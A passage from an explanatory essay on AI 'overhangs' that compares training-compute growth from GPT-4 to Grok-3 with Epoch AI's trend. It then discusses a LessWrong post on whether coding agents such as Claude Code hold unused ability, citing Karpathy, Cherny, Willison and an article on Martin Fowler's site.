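But the largest runs only returned to their long-term trend. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok-3 in February 2025, the compute of the largest known run grew 22-fold, or 5-fold a year, which matches Epoch AI's trend for the largest language models. Because GPT-4's compute is uncertain, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.4-fold to 8.1-fold a year, but even the top of that range is far slower than a 100-fold jump in a few months. Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch's data above 10^26 FLOP, and it came more than two years after ChatGPT made this kind of spending possible.

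Individual companies did increase their training compute quickly. xAI went from nothing to almost 100 times GPT-3's compute in 13 months, and Google went from PaLM 2 to a model with nearly seven times its compute in seven months. But they were following OpenAI and could learn from methods that others had developed while they held back. If every company observed a pause, there would be no leader to copy afterward. The record supports the post's claim that using up an overhang takes time, but gives much weaker support to the claim that a pause would slow hardware progress.

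### A "coding overhang"

*Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, posted on LessWrong in December 2025, applies Jones's idea to programs that write software. It begins with a complaint by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He thought he could be ten times more productive if he learned to combine the past year's tools properly. In an interview published two months earlier, he had dismissed much of the output of these tools as "slop".

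The post also quotes Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Cherny said he had added 259 sets of changes to the tool's own software in 30 days, and that the tool, running on the model Claude Opus 4.5, had written every line. The post notes that he had an incentive to promote the tool and that many of his changes may have been small.

Jones was writing about models that companies could have built but hadn't. In a coding overhang, the model already exists, but people aren't getting as much out of it as they could. Closing that gap doesn't require more chips, so it should happen faster. One commenter agreed that there was an overhang but thought organisations were perhaps the larger bottleneck, because their ordinary ways of working weren't designed for AI agents and new ones would take a long time to develop. This is similar to the institutional friction Jones and Branwen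 had in mind, except that it delays the use of a model rather than its training.

Others doubted that the models had so much unused ability. One programmer described asking Claude Code to restore a user's session after a lost connection. Claude Code could not design a working solution. When the programmer supplied one, it included the solution in its plan but failed to implement it, and a test caught the mistake. In this account, the tool still needed close supervision because of its own limits, and more skilful users could compensate for only some of them.

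By the following spring, some experienced programmers had changed how they worked. *November Inflection* (2026), published in May on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, describes November 2025 as a turning point. Its author stopped writing code by hand late that year, after almost four decades, and has since produced plenty of software with AI. The article quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who thought the models had improved gradually until they crossed "an invisible capability line" and could suddenly solve many harder problems.

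Willison's explanation competes with the idea of an overhang. If programmers changed their habits within weeks of the models becoming good enough, little useful ability had gone unused before then. Karpathy's two statements fit either view, because Anthropic released Opus 4.5 between them.
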